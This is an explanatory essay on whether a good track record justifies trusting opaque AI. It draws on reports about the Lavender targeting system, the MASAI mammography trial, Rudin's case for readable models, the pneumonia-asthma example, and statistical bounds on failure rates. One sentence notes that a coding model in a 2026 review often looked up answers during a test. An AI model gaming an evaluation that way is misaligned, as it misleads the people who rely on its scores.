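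Reports about systems in use are hard to assess because armed forces publish little about how they work. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* (Faris, 2026) repeats reports that it analysed data on 2.3 million residents of Gaza and generated up to 37,000 potential targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine cited unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. The Israeli military disputed this account, denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. No public technical documentation shows whether Lavender contains a neural network or which features determine its output.

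By the reported numbers, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Faris concludes that human control is limited mainly by how many options a system produces in the time people have to question them, and recommends regulating the pace of decisions directly. That recommendation doesn't depend on how any particular system works internally. A commander who has ten reviewers and wants each target to get 20 minutes can approve at most 30 targets an hour, however many the software proposes.

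## Can a good record justify trust in a network whose criteria are unknown?

If nobody can state a network's criteria and human reviewers often miss its mistakes, people could still trust it because it has worked well so far. Whether that trust is justified depends on how the network's record was collected and on whether the network or the cases it decides have changed since.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

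The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that such a record can justify trust, using medicine as his example. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that patients who took these drugs did better justified prescribing them. Treatments based on plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because their theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

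London concludes that evidence of a medical network's accuracy matters more than an explanation of its decisions. If an opaque network finds more tumours than a readable one, a hospital that insists on the readable one will miss more tumours. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless it benefits patients in some other way.

London doesn't think a good test score is enough, though. London thinks hospitals should use a network only for the specific task on which it has been validated, and only after it has been tested in varied settings and compared with ordinary care in a trial. Hospitals should also keep checking the network after they start using it.

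The comparison with drugs is limited because a network's record may go out of date much faster than a drug's. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, but developers can replace a network's weights with each update, and a shortcut can depend on one hospital's equipment.

### The MASAI trial

The best example of such a record comes from a Swedish trial called Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

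Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the way the mammograms were read, whatever criterion the network uses.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

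| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms did not rise significantly. A trial needs to be large to show such a difference in detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the difference was not yet statistically significant at an interim check on the first 80,033 women.

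The result on interval cancers, the trial's main measure, is less clear. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported the 12% fall without mentioning that it could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard.

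Screening with AI also found 76 more cancers, while the number of interval cancers fell by only 11. The next screening might have found many of the extra cancers anyway, and some might never have caused harm. These results don't show whether fewer women will die.

Results from elsewhere are mostly encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark's programme, and that a German study of 463,094 women found rates of 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines MASAI with two other prospective studies but advises against using the average, because the three used AI differently. One study had AI replace one of two radiologists, and another gave AI to a radiologist working alone.

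At least one radiologist still read each mammogram in MASAI. The trial's record is therefore good evidence for using Transpara that way in a programme like Sweden's, but much weaker evidence for letting the network decide alone.

### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people do not usually have to choose between accuracy and readability. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as income or blood pressure, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. Readability can also improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved its predictions much more by understanding the results and correcting the data.

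Rudin also discusses COMPAS, a secret scoring system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It isn't a neural network, but defendants can't inspect it either. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, so if staff mistype 1% of the entries, most people's forms will contain at least one mistake. On data from one Florida county, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did.

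Rudin would not accept a good record as sufficient reason to trust an opaque model, because the model can have a dangerous flaw that nobody knows to look for. The best-known example involves pneumonia.

### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features.

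The project also tested a less accurate method that learned readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A network that estimates their risk at 5% looks accurate on a held-out test, because the patients in that test also received intensive care. But if a hospital sends asthma patients home because of the low estimate, 20% will die. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would only make it look more reliable.

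The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it. The team knew ways to correct a network for asthma too, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home.

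A weaker method had learned the asthma rule, and from this Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had too. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because nobody showed directly that the networks had learned it.

London has a good reply to this example. The low estimate is correct as a prediction of who is likely to die under current care. But the hospital would be using it to decide who can safely go home, and nobody had validated it for that.

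A randomised trial would answer the right question, but perhaps only after asthma patients had died at home. It might also miss the problem if few patients had asthma, since better decisions about everyone else could hide those deaths in the average. Reading the rule exposed the problem before anyone was at risk, and that is a strong reason to look for a readable model before starting a trial.

### How an additive model works

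Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with an additive model, which is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. It calculates

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the log odds are the logarithm of the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one feature, such as age, into points. Each fᵢⱼ is a grid that does the same for two features together. Training first builds the curves, usually from many small decision trees, then looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. The pneumonia model had 46 single-feature terms and used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

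The starting value β₀ is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 points, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If the patient's other features add nothing, the total is −0.85, and the probability of death is 1/(1 + e^0.85), or 30%. If asthma subtracts 0.3 points, the risk falls to 24%. A doctor can see that the asthma term caused the drop and can set that term to zero.

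The points are a faithful explanation because the model adds them up. They showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, perhaps because those patients got earlier or more intensive care too. Nobody on the original project had noticed this.

Even a readable model can have too many terms for anyone to check carefully. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmissions had more than 4,000, so they showed only the terms that mattered most for each patient. Krishnamoorthy (2026) explains in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* that the search for pairs may also miss two features that predict something together but almost nothing separately. Pay schedule and repayment schedule were such a pair in the example of borrowers who repay only if the two match.

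### What readability costs

On the pneumonia data, the additive model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model achieved most of that improvement.

Recent comparisons also found that an explainable model performed about as well as opaque ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could identify people who had had a heart attack from the health survey answers of 442,067 Americans. An explainable boosting machine, which is a modern additive model, and a neural network both had an AUC of 0.843, and the best of the ten had 0.844. On Krishnamoorthy's 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial, the same kind of additive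 model averaged 0.919, while two kinds of boosted trees, which are opaque but usually accurate, averaged 0.917.

An opaque model can win most comparisons in a benchmark while being only slightly more accurate than an additive one. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) rated models on 51 datasets with the Elo system from chess. In one of its tables, the additive model scores 1,292 and the top model 1,569, which means the top model would win about 83% of comparisons. But Elo counts how often a model wins, so a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1.

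Some readable models perform far worse than unreadable ones. The tests in *XNNTab* (2025) use a score that gives every class equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression, a readable model, scored 0.782 and boosted trees scored 0.815. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and boosted trees 0.974, although a decision tree, which is also readable, reached 0.932. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods with one another on 79 yes-or-no tasks and found no stable ranking. A developer who tries only one readable method therefore can't conclude that readability reduces accuracy.

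All these comparisons use tables of named features. An additive model of a mammogram would need a curve for each pixel, and the curves would mean little because the same pixel shows different tissue in different women. Rudin accepts that deep networks have major advantages with images, but thinks developers can make them somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy. For now, Rudin's argument is strongest for lenders and courts, and London's is strongest for medical images.

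A readable model may lead to better decisions even when it is less accurate. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge of "lethal prejudice" by pointing out that clinicians may prefer a readable system. Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time and a network is right 90% of the time. If the doctors follow the network in a random half of their cases, they will be right about 85% of the time. They would do better if they always followed a readable model that was right 88% of the time. Whether doctors behave like this has to be measured, though, and the experiments on human review showed that doctors can also follow bad advice too readily.

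### What 3,000 clean cases prove

Suppose a network has handled n cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a network fails on each case independently with probability p, its chance of handling n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For large n, this chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, and smaller when p is higher. A clean record over n cases therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

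After 3,000 cases without a failure, a network's true failure rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000. A bank that wants to show a rate below 1 in a million needs three million cases without a failure. If one of the 3,000 cases fails, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 630.

The rule is especially hard to meet when failures are rare and terrible. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving system would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, from deaths alone, that its rate is lower. Developers can learn faster from less serious crashes, but then they have to assume that the causes of minor crashes also predict deadly ones.

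The bound is also an average over all cases. Among 3,000 loan applicants, about 150 would have yearly pay, so a clean record shows only that the network fails on fewer than 2% of applicants with yearly pay. If the 3,000 cases are X-rays from 300 patients, they aren't independent, and the true bound may be several times higher.

The bound also assumes that the bank detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bank normally can't tell when it has wrongly refused a reliable borrower, because nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. It could therefore have no defaults on the loans it made and still have refused thousands of people for no good reason.

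### New cases and new versions

A clean record shows how well the network handles cases like those it has already decided. Suppose 1% of next year's applicants are of a kind the bank has never seen, and the network fails on all of them. Its overall failure rate could then reach about 1.1%, although its record supported a bound of 0.1%.

A good record sometimes carries over. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their models unchanged to 430,755 people who answered the survey a year later, and the AUC stayed within 0.002 of its earlier value. However, they had prepared for two questions becoming optional for states by using only features that the main questionnaire covered in both years.

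An update can also make a network's record out of date. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and its results don't automatically apply to later versions. Experiments by D'Amour and colleagues showed that retrained copies of a network can behave differently even when the data is the same.

A hospital doesn't have to start again from nothing, because the new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two disagree. Its failure rate is therefore at most

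old failure rate + share of cases on which the versions disagree

Suppose the old version of a network handled 3,000 cases without a failure, and the new version agrees with it on another 3,000 from the same source. The new version's failure rate is then below about 0.2%, with at least 90% confidence. This comparison is easy to make because nobody needs to know the right answers. If the versions disagree on 2% of cases, however, the old record shows only that the new failure rate is below about 2.1%, and someone should examine the disagreements.

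### Reused tests and leaked answers

A company can produce a clean record by trying many networks on the same test. Suppose it has 50 networks, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 cases. Each has about a 5% chance of handling a given set of 3,000 cases without a failure. If their failures are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will have a clean record, and the company can advertise that one. Real networks share many of their mistakes, which lowers the chance, but a buyer who sees only the chosen network can't work out by how much. Testing that network once more on fresh cases solves the problem.

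Test data can also include features that reveal the answer, a problem researchers call leakage. Dozens of studies had reported AUCs of about 0.89 for detecting heart disease from the survey that Bin Tareaf and colleagues used. The data included whether a person had already been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease, and whether they had had a chest CT scan. Such information often exists only because doctors have already found a heart problem, so it does little to help find undiagnosed people. Removing these two features lowered the AUC of all ten models by about 0.05.

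The additive model used the leaked features as readily as the neural network did. A readable model makes such a problem visible, but someone still has to look at the features and realise that they reveal the answer.

Leaks are common enough to affect standard benchmarks. Erickson and colleagues reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept only 51. They excluded some because of leaks that nobody could undo, and many for other reasons, such as duplication or unsuitable licences.

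A language model's training data may include a test's questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Contamination may explain part of the drop in scores that Bedi and colleagues found in 2025 when they altered medical exam questions. Models can also look up answers during a test, as the coding model in Cursor's 2026 review often did.

MASAI avoided these problems because the cancers were still undiagnosed when the network scored the mammograms.

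### What reliability and faithfulness justify

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, separate two kinds of evidence that people often combine. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens. Reliability justifies using the model's predictions as evidence about cases like those people have tested it on. A faithful explanation justifies statements about what the model relies on. Reliability and a faithful explanation together still don't justify a claim about how the world works.

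The asthma rule reliably predicted deaths under current care, and the readable model showed it accurately, but asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. Doctors recognised the problem because they knew how hospitals treated patients with asthma.

As the chest-tube example showed, a shortcut can also work at every hospital that tests the network. Oh and Jin's example is the patient's position during a chest X-ray. If sick patients lie differently from healthy ones everywhere, adding hospitals to the record won't expose the shortcut. Exposing it requires editing the images or finding a ward that positions every patient the same way.

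Oh and Jin write about scientific models, but their distinction is also useful for decisions. A randomised trial goes further than an ordinary accuracy test because it changes what happens to people and measures the result. The MASAI trial justifies the claim that this way of reading mammograms finds more cancers. It doesn't show which features of an image indicate cancer, but a woman who attends screening may not need to know that. A loan applicant who wants to qualify next year does need to know what counted against her, and she can't learn that from a trial result.

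### Where trials are possible

| Use | Can a randomised trial test it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | yes | interval cancers take up to two years to appear |
| Credit | partly | the bank must lend to some people it would normally refuse |
| Self-driving cars | partly | deaths are too rare, and the software keeps changing |
| Military targeting | no | nobody could ethically assign attacks at random |

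Mammography suits a trial unusually well because thousands of women attend screening every month, the outcome becomes clear within a few years, and a radiologist can catch some of the network's mistakes. Blackman reviews the arguments about explainability in medicine and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

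A bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants its network would refuse, then see how many repay. This costs money and may leave some people with debts they can't afford, but it is the most direct way to learn how often the refusals are wrong.

Rudin's proposals are more attractive where nobody can run a good trial. The stronger one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are. A bank could measure this by training an additive model on the files it already has. If the two models were equally accurate, the bank would find it hard to justify using the opaque one to refuse people.
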